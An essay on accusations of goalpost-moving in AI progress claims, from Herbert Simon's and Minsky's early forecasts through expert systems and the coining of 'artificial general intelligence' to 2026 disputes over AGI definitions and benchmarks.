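# Goalpost-moving in claims about AI progress, from Simon's 1965 prediction to the benchmarks of 2026

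## What counts as moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after the outcome is known or nearly known, without saying so. The phrase comes from football, where a keeper who shifts a post during play gains an unfair advantage. In debate, someone commits this fallacy by asking for evidence, getting it, and then asking for more as though they had never made the first request.

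People have accused one another of moving the goalposts on artificial intelligence (AI) for decades. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and people still argue over what would make such a prediction true. Today the argument is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability. There is no agreement on a more precise definition. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that even practitioners hold starkly different views of what AGI is.

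### Two opposite charges

Sceptics are accused of raising the bar when they demand more of a machine than they first asked, usually after it has met the first demand. Deni Ellis Béchard made the common form of this charge in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in *Scientific American* in November 2025. Chess had long served as a stand-in for thinking, but it soon mattered less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Each time a machine clears the bar, Béchard wrote, "we raise it". The tendency to stop regarding an ability as real intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect. The *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) is harsher and argues that hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" amount to dogma.

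Developers face the reverse charge, that they narrow the definition until their product qualifies, by counting fewer kinds of task or requiring a lower share of them than before. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* comment with a similar argument. They said claims of AGI's arrival confuse high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) with real-world flexibility, which was historically the point of the term. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, added a motive, arguing that definitions vary widely, mostly in ways that suit the finances of the organisations trying to build AGI. But neither differences between organisations' definitions nor a motive to lower a standard shows that any organisation lowered its own.

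George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after every advance to keep the two apart, and that the leading laboratories are now trying to erase the distinction. Both charges can be true, since they concern different people. Both also assume that someone once set a definite criterion, and often nobody did.

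### Target and proxy

The target is the ability we care about, and the proxy is the test we use to stand for it. A driving examiner cares whether candidates drive safely and uses a half-hour route to find out. If candidates have started memorising the route, switching to a new one fixes the proxy without changing the target. But if the examiner starts failing car drivers because they cannot handle a lorry, the target has changed.

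Many people who once treated chess as a measure of intelligence were relying on the hypothesis that only something able to think could play it well. Deep Blue played superbly and could do nothing else. Anyone who dropped chess as a proxy for that reason could defend the change, because they had learned something about chess. Someone who had said that mastery of chess simply *is* intelligence can't use that defence, because choosing a new test would change what they meant by intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring took a position of that kind about people in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) revisits his remark in its study of AGI definitions.

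The blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, calls a failed proxy a false summit, a ridge mistaken for the top. Abilities that once seemed sufficient for reasoning or creativity no longer seem so after language models acquire them, but the essay rejects as "too quick" the conclusion that we simply keep moving the goalposts. We can discover that a proxy was inadequate without changing the goal it stood for.

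A sceptic can say after any success that the test was only a proxy, which is why the complaint from Chen and colleagues has force. The excuse becomes credible when the sceptic can point to a failure at the target itself, such as a machine that passes the test but fails on related problems that any person who passed would find easy. Naming the next test before a machine passes it helps more. If the sceptic keeps discarding proxies and never names another, no result could meet their standard.

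### Five respects in which a definition can change

Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The list should also include what share of the tasks a machine must manage and how it must show success.

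People can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has achieved AGI, because they differ on which tasks count. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they granted that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the two never explained why these weaknesses mattered less than skill at translation or writing code. Other researchers consider arithmetic and logic necessary for AGI.

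The share of human work that a machine must be able to do varies even under a single label. Expert surveys use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that defined HLMI as carrying out *most* professions at least as well as a typical human. OpenAI's charter also says "most", referring to economically valuable work. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson avoided a cut-off by proposing to track the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

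Definitions also differ in which humans they compare machines with. Chen and colleagues count children, average adults and Einstein all as generally intelligent, so they require only that a machine fall somewhere within the human range. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises in an article for the University of California: ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and discoveries of a kind few humans ever make. In their judgement, the best models meet the lower two. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such claims, objects to using the average untrained person as a yardstick. He writes that it "drops the basketball rim from 10 feet to 7", since nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at sums. How well a machine performs is also separate from how many things it can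 do. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

Definitions of AGI set different conditions on cost, autonomy, physical action and learning on the job. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems", whereas Chen and colleagues hold that intelligence does not require autonomy. Early tests often required physical action. The machine Marvin Minsky described in 1970 would grease a car as well as read Shakespeare, and the later "coffee test" requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recounts. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" leaves physical tasks out. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) distinguishes a system that works well under supervision from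 one that people can leave alone because it remembers and learns from experience, like an employee with the keys to the office. The column argues that people who say AI has reached human level nearly always mean the supervised kind, while those who deny it mean the unsupervised kind or something beyond any human.

The last element is how success is shown, which can be by a test score, real work or somebody's judgement. Scores depend on the rules of the test, though they look the firmest of the three. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness, the software that passes a model its task and manages its memory and tools during a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The scoring rule matters too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains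 that the benchmark measures how few actions a system needs, because recording only completion would not show how efficiently it learned. As a test of real work, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested giving a machine $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within months. The Turing test relies on the judgement of a person who converses by text with an unseen human and an unseen machine and has to say which is which. Microsoft and OpenAI also chose judgement. Their October 2025 agreement requires an expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, Scientific American reported.

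An invented case shows how these settings interact. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of paid work of equal value, 70 at a desk and 30 manual. A system named Clerk, with a person on call to correct it, matches the average worker's test score in 63 kinds of desk work and the expert's in 30. When it works alone for a month and has to learn the firm's habits as it goes, it matches the average worker in 28. When paying clients judge its work instead of a test, they find it as good as an average worker's in 42. It does no manual work. Under the starting definition, AGI must match the average worker's test score in more than half of desk work, with help on call.

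| Change to the starting definition | Clerk's result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 of 70 (90%) | Yes |
| Tasks: all paid work | 63 of 100 (63%) | Yes |
| Share: every kind of desk work | 63 of 70 (90%) | No |
| Humans: experts | 30 of 70 (43%) | No |
| Conditions: alone for a month | 28 of 70 (40%) | No |
| Success: clients' verdict | 42 of 70 (60%) | Yes |
| Tasks and success, both as above | 42 of 100 (42%) | No |

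Clerk is the same machine in every row. Counting all paid work doesn't change the verdict, and neither does asking the clients, but doing both reverses it. Anyone checking for moved goalposts therefore has to compare whole definitions, because changes that look harmless on their own can change the verdict when combined.

Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance. It failed under definitions based on a profile of human mental abilities or on efficiency in learning new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that machines had replaced labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement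 of it.

### A three-part check

An accusation of goalpost-moving is justified only if the same speaker or institution set both the old and new standards for the same target and did not announce the change.

With companies, it is easy to misjudge whether two statements come from the same speaker. OpenAI's charter states the company's position. But when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI in September 2026 that "for me personally, I do think we're there", he was expressly speaking for himself. Comparing his remark with the charter therefore shows little about the company unless the company adopts the remark.

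It is harder to establish that the target has stayed the same, because people can reinterpret loose wording. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus answers accusations of goalpost-moving by citing a definition he wrote in May 2023, which requires flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or better than a human's. A dated text is the right kind of defence, but "comparable" doesn't set an exact standard for any of these qualities, so a person could become stricter about all of them without changing the wording.

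People may change their standards if they do so openly. Someone who says "I used to think this test was enough, and here is why I no longer do" has left the old standard on the record for others to use. The same goes for people who publicly give up the term, as Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei did when she called AGI "outdated," according to Gizmodo. Others may suspect the motive for such a change, but it was not hidden from them.

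Most loose accusations of goalpost-moving fail because they are about "we" or "the field" rather than a particular speaker, and a group can appear to change its mind when none of its members has. Suppose ten sceptics disagree from the start about how capable a machine must be to count as intelligent, with thresholds from 1 to 10 and an average of 5.5. When a machine reaches level 4, four of them concede and leave the argument, and the average among the remaining six is 7.5. A journalist who interviews "the sceptics" before and after will find that their average threshold has risen by two points, though no individual's threshold has changed. The illusion is stronger with only two people. If one says in 1990 that chess would prove intelligence and another says in 1998 that it never could, a reader who remembers the opinions but forgets the names sees a single retreating critic.

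The same illusion can arise with developers. Developers with the lowest thresholds announce AGI first, so early announcements will always make the industry's standard look low. People have also long disagreed about what intelligence is. Aguilera Briones notes that a survey of usage two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions. Many people could therefore reject a machine's latest success on grounds they had held all along.

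An exchange from September 2026 is a good test of the check. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to Astra, and Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to develop one definition of AGI and was now pointing to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The speaker is the same, but whether the target is the same depends on how one reads the ten tasks. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed them, saying that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The accusation looks unproven, since the tasks already existed when Huang posted and Marcus cited them openly. Still, Marcus has two standards on record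 and used the harder one, so it would be fair to ask him which applies. Huang's claim contains no standard, so showing that he narrowed the definition would require finding an earlier definition of his and a later one.

### What the evidence can show

Dated texts are the best evidence for the check because they show who asked for what, and when. They are weak evidence of motive, and one author's text cannot represent a whole field. Test records show what a machine scored and under which rules, but not whether the test was a good proxy. Case reports can follow one named speaker through an episode, but reporters tend to pick striking episodes, so even many reports are little help in judging how common the behaviour is.

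Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. A researcher can tell some participants about a machine's success, tell others nothing, and compare what each group then says about intelligence. But the participants are seldom the experts whose consistency is in question. Surveys can detect a shift across a whole profession by asking many people the same question at different dates. However, different people may answer each time, which brings back the problem of the ten sceptics. Wording also matters enormously. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same event.

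## What Simon and his contemporaries predicted

### Four predictions for 1967

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk on computers and management that he had written with Allen Newell, and *Operations Research* published it early the next year. The audience specialised in what Simon and Newell called well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most of an executive's decisions, such as how to word a sick-leave policy or judge a school system, don't fit that description. The two men argued that computers could now start on these problems too by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. But Simon warned, in a passage reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

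Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

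Simon still stood by all four predictions in October 1964, with three years to go, when *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) surveyed the field for *Fortune*.

| Prediction for 1967 | Position in October 1964 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | No program played much better than an advanced novice | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late |
| Important new theorem | A program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had found its own proofs of known theorems, at least one of them shorter than the published proof | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s |
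| Music that critics value | The *Illiac Suite*, composed by computer, had a poor reputation | No clear date, since Simon did not say which critics |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Programs modelled some verbal learning and problem solving | No clear date, since Simon did not say how to count theories |

Only the chess prediction has an indisputable outcome, because chess has a champion. Whether the others came true depends on how their wording is read. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, but a person had thought of it, so a strict reader could say that the machine had not discovered anything. The music prediction is looser still. In the talk itself, Simon mentioned a "competent judge" who found the Illiac computer's music aesthetically interesting, so a generous reader could almost have declared success in 1957. But Burck reported in 1964 that one of the milder comments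 on the suite was that repeated hearings tended to exasperate people.

Many of the first AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought, according to a 1983 history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016). Muehlhauser was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, and tracked down many early forecasts to read them in context. Simon also made a broader claim in the talk, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date. Muehlhauser finds the claim's meaning unclear, though he thinks it sounds like a forecast of highly general machines within a few decades.

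Burck's article also contains early versions of both charges of goalpost-moving. Newell and Simon defined creativity as producing effective surprise, and held that a program able to rewrite itself from experience might one day do so. People would then have to call the machine creative, they wrote, "or we shall have to change our definition of creativity". Critics answered that this definition might be too narrow, because it allowed too little for the motives and emotions behind human work. Both sides stated their terms before any machine had been tested against them, so neither had moved a goalpost.

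### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", but people often date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in *The shape of automation for men and management*. The twenty years ended in 1980, or in 1985 if counted from the book.

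Simon wrote the essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of the business school at Carnegie Tech, where he taught. The economist Langlois explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) that Simon used the essay to describe how people and machines would share the work of a company in 1985. His description has a technical part and an economic part. The famous sentence belongs to the technical part and opens with the word "technologically", which most quotations leave out.

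Simon's technical predictions were as bold as his reputation suggests. He wrote elsewhere in the essay that it would be possible in much less than twenty-five years to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but thought engineers were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs.

In his economic predictions, by contrast, Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as some manual work and operating earth-moving equipment. They would also keep some non-routine problem-solving and services that require meeting face to face. Fewer people would do a company's daily work, and more would maintain the system that did it. He also suggested that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

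Comparative advantage connects the two parts. Under this principle from the economics of trade, each party should do the work at which it is *relatively* best, even if the other party is better at everything. Simon illustrated it with office jobs. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

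His ratios are enough for a worked example with a clerk and a computer. In an hour, the clerk can do 10 sums or type 10 letters, while the computer can do 10,000 sums or type 1,000 letters. Each letter therefore means ten fewer sums if the computer types it, but only one fewer if the clerk does.

Suppose the firm needs 500 letters an hour and as many sums as possible. If the clerk does sums, the computer spends half the hour typing, and together they produce 5,010 sums. If the clerk types 10 of the letters instead, the computer types the other 490 in 49% of the hour and does 5,100 sums in the rest. The firm gains 90 sums by having the clerk type, even though the computer types a hundred times faster.

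The same numbers also limit what the clerk can earn. Ten letters take the computer 36 seconds, so an hour of the clerk's time is worth no more to the firm than 36 seconds of computing. That is at most $10 if computing costs $1,000 an hour, and ten cents if it costs $10 an hour. A participant in the blog discussion *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* (2009) objects that the principle may be mathematically correct and still imply a wage "so low as to be meaningless". Simon's argument guarantees people a role, but that role pays well only if computing is expensive or scarce.

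Simon did not expect that problem in his own lifetime or his children's. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he answered a review by Robert Heilbroner, who feared that automation would bring unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon replied that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment, and pointed out that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical progress. He also defended his forecasts that average income would be $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046.

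### Was it a forecast of human-level AI?

Readers usually treat the prediction as a plain failure. *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry on the prediction-tracking website AGIRecord, gives the due date as 1985 and marks the forecast incorrect because no general-purpose machine could then perform arbitrary human work. Muehlhauser, however, argues that in context it "isn't so clear" that Simon meant high-level machine intelligence or anything like it, since Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage in many areas.

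Muehlhauser's reason is inconclusive, because Simon could expect people to keep working and still believe that machines would be able to do everything people did. The clerk in the example keeps a job even though the computer is better at both tasks. The distinction between what machines can do and what firms will use them for was also familiar at the time. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, predicts that as the technical problems of programming are solved, the choice between man and computer will depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

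But his doubt is justified if the term is used as in expert surveys, which require machines to be cheaper than workers as well as better. Simon expected people to remain the cheaper choice for some jobs. He also didn't write about a single machine. A thousand specialised devices, one for each occupation, would fulfil his prediction even though none of them had broad ability. AGIRecord added the "general-purpose machine". Simon's income figures also support the doubt. They double every twenty years, growing about 3.5% a year, and don't accelerate in the decades after he expected machines to be capable of any work.

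Simon did, however, predict that computers would soon duplicate the brain's problem-solving, which is close to what people now mean by human-level AI. His prediction is most fairly read as a forecast about technical capability, and it failed on either date, because no collection of machines could do all the work a person could in 1980 or 1985. He did not forecast that machines would replace most workers, so the survival of human jobs does not count against him. Langlois thinks the economic half of the essay holds up "remarkably well", because Simon foresaw a service economy in which people do the maintenance, design, management and personal service.

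Simon judged his predictions far more kindly than AGIRecord did. According to Langlois's second-hand account, Simon said in a 1994 interview with *Omni* magazine, nine years after the later of the two due dates, that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. Four times the predicted ten years leads to 1997, three years after the interview, so either Simon was making a new forecast or Langlois, writing in 2002, supplied the figure with hindsight.

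If Simon did mean all his predictions, including the one about any work, he must have been reading his own words very loosely. That would be similar to narrowing the definition, but milder, because he would have kept the wording and accepted less as fulfilling it. But Langlois does not record what Simon counted as success, so nobody can show that Simon changed his standard. Langlois says that whether computers have duplicated human cognitive skills depends on "what one wants to count".

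### Good, Minsky and the *Life* article

Other founders were as hopeful as Simon, and some revised their dates. Muehlhauser traces four forecasts by the mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Once such a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science. In 1962 he put this at 1978, at a cost of between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, would exist before the century ended. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten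 years.

Good's central date moved about fifteen years later in little more than a decade. He was not moving the goalposts, because he published each estimate before the previous one had expired and anyone could see the change. But his wording also changed, from a "really useful" brain to a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. The later date may partly reflect this harder target rather than a gloomier view of progress.

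Marvin Minsky of MIT was more consistent. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. Burck reported in 1964 that Minsky expected computers to be smarter than men in many ways in thirty years. In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". All three statements fit a horizon of roughly thirty years, but they differ in strength. Minsky raised only a possibility in 1961 and expressed a conviction in 1967, and the 1964 prediction that computers would be smarter in many ways falls short of surpassing people in general intelligence.

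The best-known forecast attributed to Minsky is much bolder, but he denied making it. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. The machine would then teach itself, reach genius level within months and have incalculable powers a few months later.

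Muehlhauser collects reasons to doubt the quotation. Two histories of the field report that Minsky denied it in writing soon after it appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that the team never demonstrated anything for him because it was changing computer systems during his visit. Darrach nevertheless described the robot hurrying from office to office. He misspelled its name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot, once programmed with basic instructions, could work on the moon for months without direction from earth, although according to one of the histories it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

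Minsky's other forecasts are a further reason to distrust the quotation. He wrote of a generation in 1967, so he would have had to cut his estimate to a few years by 1970, with no breakthrough to explain the change. But Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, though the earliest source Muehlhauser found for that dates from 1981. Darrach also wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable was wishful and asked for fifteen years, which would still have been very optimistic. The quotation is too doubtful to show that Minsky made a failed forecast, or to serve as a standard that he or anyone else later abandoned.

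### Contemporaries who expected less

In March 1960, the same year as Simon's essay, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published a different forecast for the next twenty years. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs or converting other people's figures.

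Licklider took his date from a study group on Air Force research, which did not expect machines alone to do much thinking or problem-solving of military significance until 1980. Simon's twenty years also ended in 1980, but his claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can do was far larger. Licklider did not rely on the group's estimate. It left five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Both men expected people to work beside computers in 1980, Simon because of cost and Licklider because computers would still be unable to do the people's share.

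Others shared Licklider's caution. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was a bridge a long way off, "if we ever have to cross" it. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program regularly beat him, told Burck that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss tasks with computers almost as they did with employees. But he insisted that a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how. The psychologist Ulric Neisser doubted that anyone would soon program the emotions and mixed motives that he considered part of human intelligence.

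At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Without a deadline, Minsky could not lose the bet.

The most thorough critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the report unconvincing, concluded after reading it that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded at the time, and when they did, they often misrepresented him.

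Dreyfus was easy to misread, however. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", although other passages in the report show that he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day, in which people wrote out symbols and rules for the machine to follow. A computer that later does one of these things by another method refutes the broad claim but not the narrower one. A defender of Dreyfus who then points to the narrower claim is not moving the goalposts, because it was in print in 1965. But a critic who quotes the broad claim is also quoting what Dreyfus wrote. Langlois, citing a later edition of the book, attributes to Dreyfus the strong view that computers will never do what human brains can do.

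### The turn to expert systems

According to the histories Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had realised by the mid-1970s how hard it would be to build a general machine. Many turned to expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

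Anyone who remembered the 1960s could suspect that researchers had quietly replaced the goal of a thinking program with that of a useful one, and some of the evidence fits. The clearest admission that Muehlhauser quotes came only in 1995, when Nils Nilsson wrote that AI had changed its focus during the 1970s from general problem-solving to expert programs, partly because the general problem was "very hard". After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, and the earlier forecasts lapsed rather than being withdrawn.

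Several leading researchers did urge caution at the time. In 1977 McCarthy said that future work would need "conceptual breakthroughs", which he thought could take anywhere from five to five hundred years. Patrick Winston complained to *Fortune* in 1982 that "we're being whipsawed by our history" of exaggeration, and feared that romantic expectations would again end in disappointment. At a panel in 1984, when business was booming and he had commercial reasons to keep quiet, Drew McDermott warned colleagues of an "AI winter", a collapse that might follow if expectations were too high.

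Minsky is the best test of the charge of goalpost-moving, because his statements from before and after the turn are both on record. In 1967 he expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. In 1984, when he could easily have cited expert systems as evidence that this was happening, he and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that the systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques and that significant advances in computer intelligence would have to wait for future breakthroughs. He kept the old target and conceded that the field was not close to it.

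To narrow the definition, researchers would have had to present programs such as R1 as the intelligence they had once promised. There was some loose talk of that kind, as when *Fortune* opened its 1982 article with the prospect of giving a computer "genuine intelligence", but most of the article was about the difficulty of getting even simple programs to work. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed and leans towards the view that the excitement of the 1980s was about profitable, narrow software. On that view, researchers changed what they worked on but not what would count as success. They never announced the change in one place, but it was not "silent", because enough of them admitted the reason for it in print at the time.

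## How the term "artificial general intelligence" arose

### Why some researchers wanted a new name

In the 1990s most AI researchers still worked on programs that each handled a single problem, such as chess, medical diagnosis or algebra. Pennachin and Goertzel call such programs "narrow AI" in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of a book they edited. The two software developers still wanted a general machine, and they describe how even the boldest projects had narrowed in scope. Doug Lenat's Cyc began in the 1980s as an attempt to create true AI by writing down all of common sense in formal logic. It produced a useful database and a specialised reasoning engine. Soar, a project of Simon's old collaborator Allen Newell, had once seemed to aim at human-level intelligence but became a tool for testing theories of cognition in limited domains.

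Peter Voss was another developer who wanted to return to the older goal. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue that the intelligence in narrow systems comes from the programmer, who works out how to solve the problem and leaves the machine to carry out the solution. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, make the same complaint about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They compare the extensive reprogramming Watson would have needed for health care to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

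Other researchers welcomed the narrowing, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought it had made the field more rigorous, because people now built on existing theories and tested their claims. Two researchers gave *Scientific American* different accounts of why the new term caught on. Melanie Mitchell described it as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, called it "a pejorative", because it implied that everyone else's research was frivolous. She pointed out that many of the narrow projects, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

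The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, but Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* gives two reasons for avoiding that phrase. First, it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting when Deep Blue was rather strong at chess. Second, the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the hypothesis, which he rejected, that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. Two people could therefore agree that a machine does every human job and still disagree about whether it is strong AI in Searle's sense.

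### Gubrud's definition of 1997

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote it for a talk on what would happen if countries could use tiny self-copying machines to make weapons. Each round of copying that a country missed would leave it with about half its rival's forces, so no country could risk starting late. Gubrud argued that reliance on people had so far limited the scale of military production, because even motivated workers get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. He thought advanced AI would remove that limit, with or without nanotechnology.

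His definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence" sets three conditions. The systems must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which describes how a machine is built more than what it can do. A fast, complex machine could meet this condition without being useful for anything. The systems must also be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", which requires some form of learning and rules out Deep Blue. Finally, they must be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

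The last clause extends the definition to physical work. Gubrud's examples include running a mine or a factory and flying an aeroplane, as well as analysing intelligence data and planning a battle, so a machine that could only write reports would not qualify. But he wrote of replacing human *brains* in these tasks. In an aircraft, for example, the AI would make the pilot's decisions and use the existing controls. The definition leaves open whether such a system must also be able to lay bricks or dress a wound, since that depends on how much of the work one attributes to intelligence and how much to hands.

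Gubrud avoided the difficulty with "strong AI" by stating that the systems need not be "conscious" or have any ability irrelevant to their use. His phrase "essentially any" set a demanding standard for how much of the work a system must be able to do, but he named no test, cost limit or level of human skill for judging whether a system met it. He may not have thought a precise threshold was worth setting, because he expected AI to develop in varied and unexpected forms and to bypass human equivalence.

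### The second coinage

Goertzel and Pennachin came to the same term separately. Around 2002 they were editing a collection of papers on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other suggestions less. He did like that it echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

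Voss remembers the credit differently. In his account with Jovanović, several researchers had decided by 2001 to write a book about returning to the original vision of AI, and in 2002 three of them, Goertzel, Legg and Voss, coined the term for its title. Both accounts give the same date and occasion. Goertzel's is more detailed and gives the credit to someone else, which makes it somewhat more believable. But both men were writing years later and neither quotes the original emails, so Voss may have contributed to the discussion in a way Goertzel left out.

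None of them seems to have known about Gubrud. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) write in the preface to *Artificial general intelligence* that nobody had named this body of work before and that "in this book we christen it". Goertzel recalls being told of Gubrud's 1997 paper a few years after he had adopted the term. The two men worked not far apart in Maryland but had never met. Goertzel also asked his readers to tell him of any earlier use, so 1997 is only the earliest known date.

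Sources also disagree on the book's publication date. Goertzel gives it as 2005, but the book's bibliographic entry and the reference list of Voss and Jovanović both have 2007, which is the better date to cite. In the same post, Goertzel misdates the second AGI conference, placing it in 2010, whereas Adams and colleagues list it as AGI-09.

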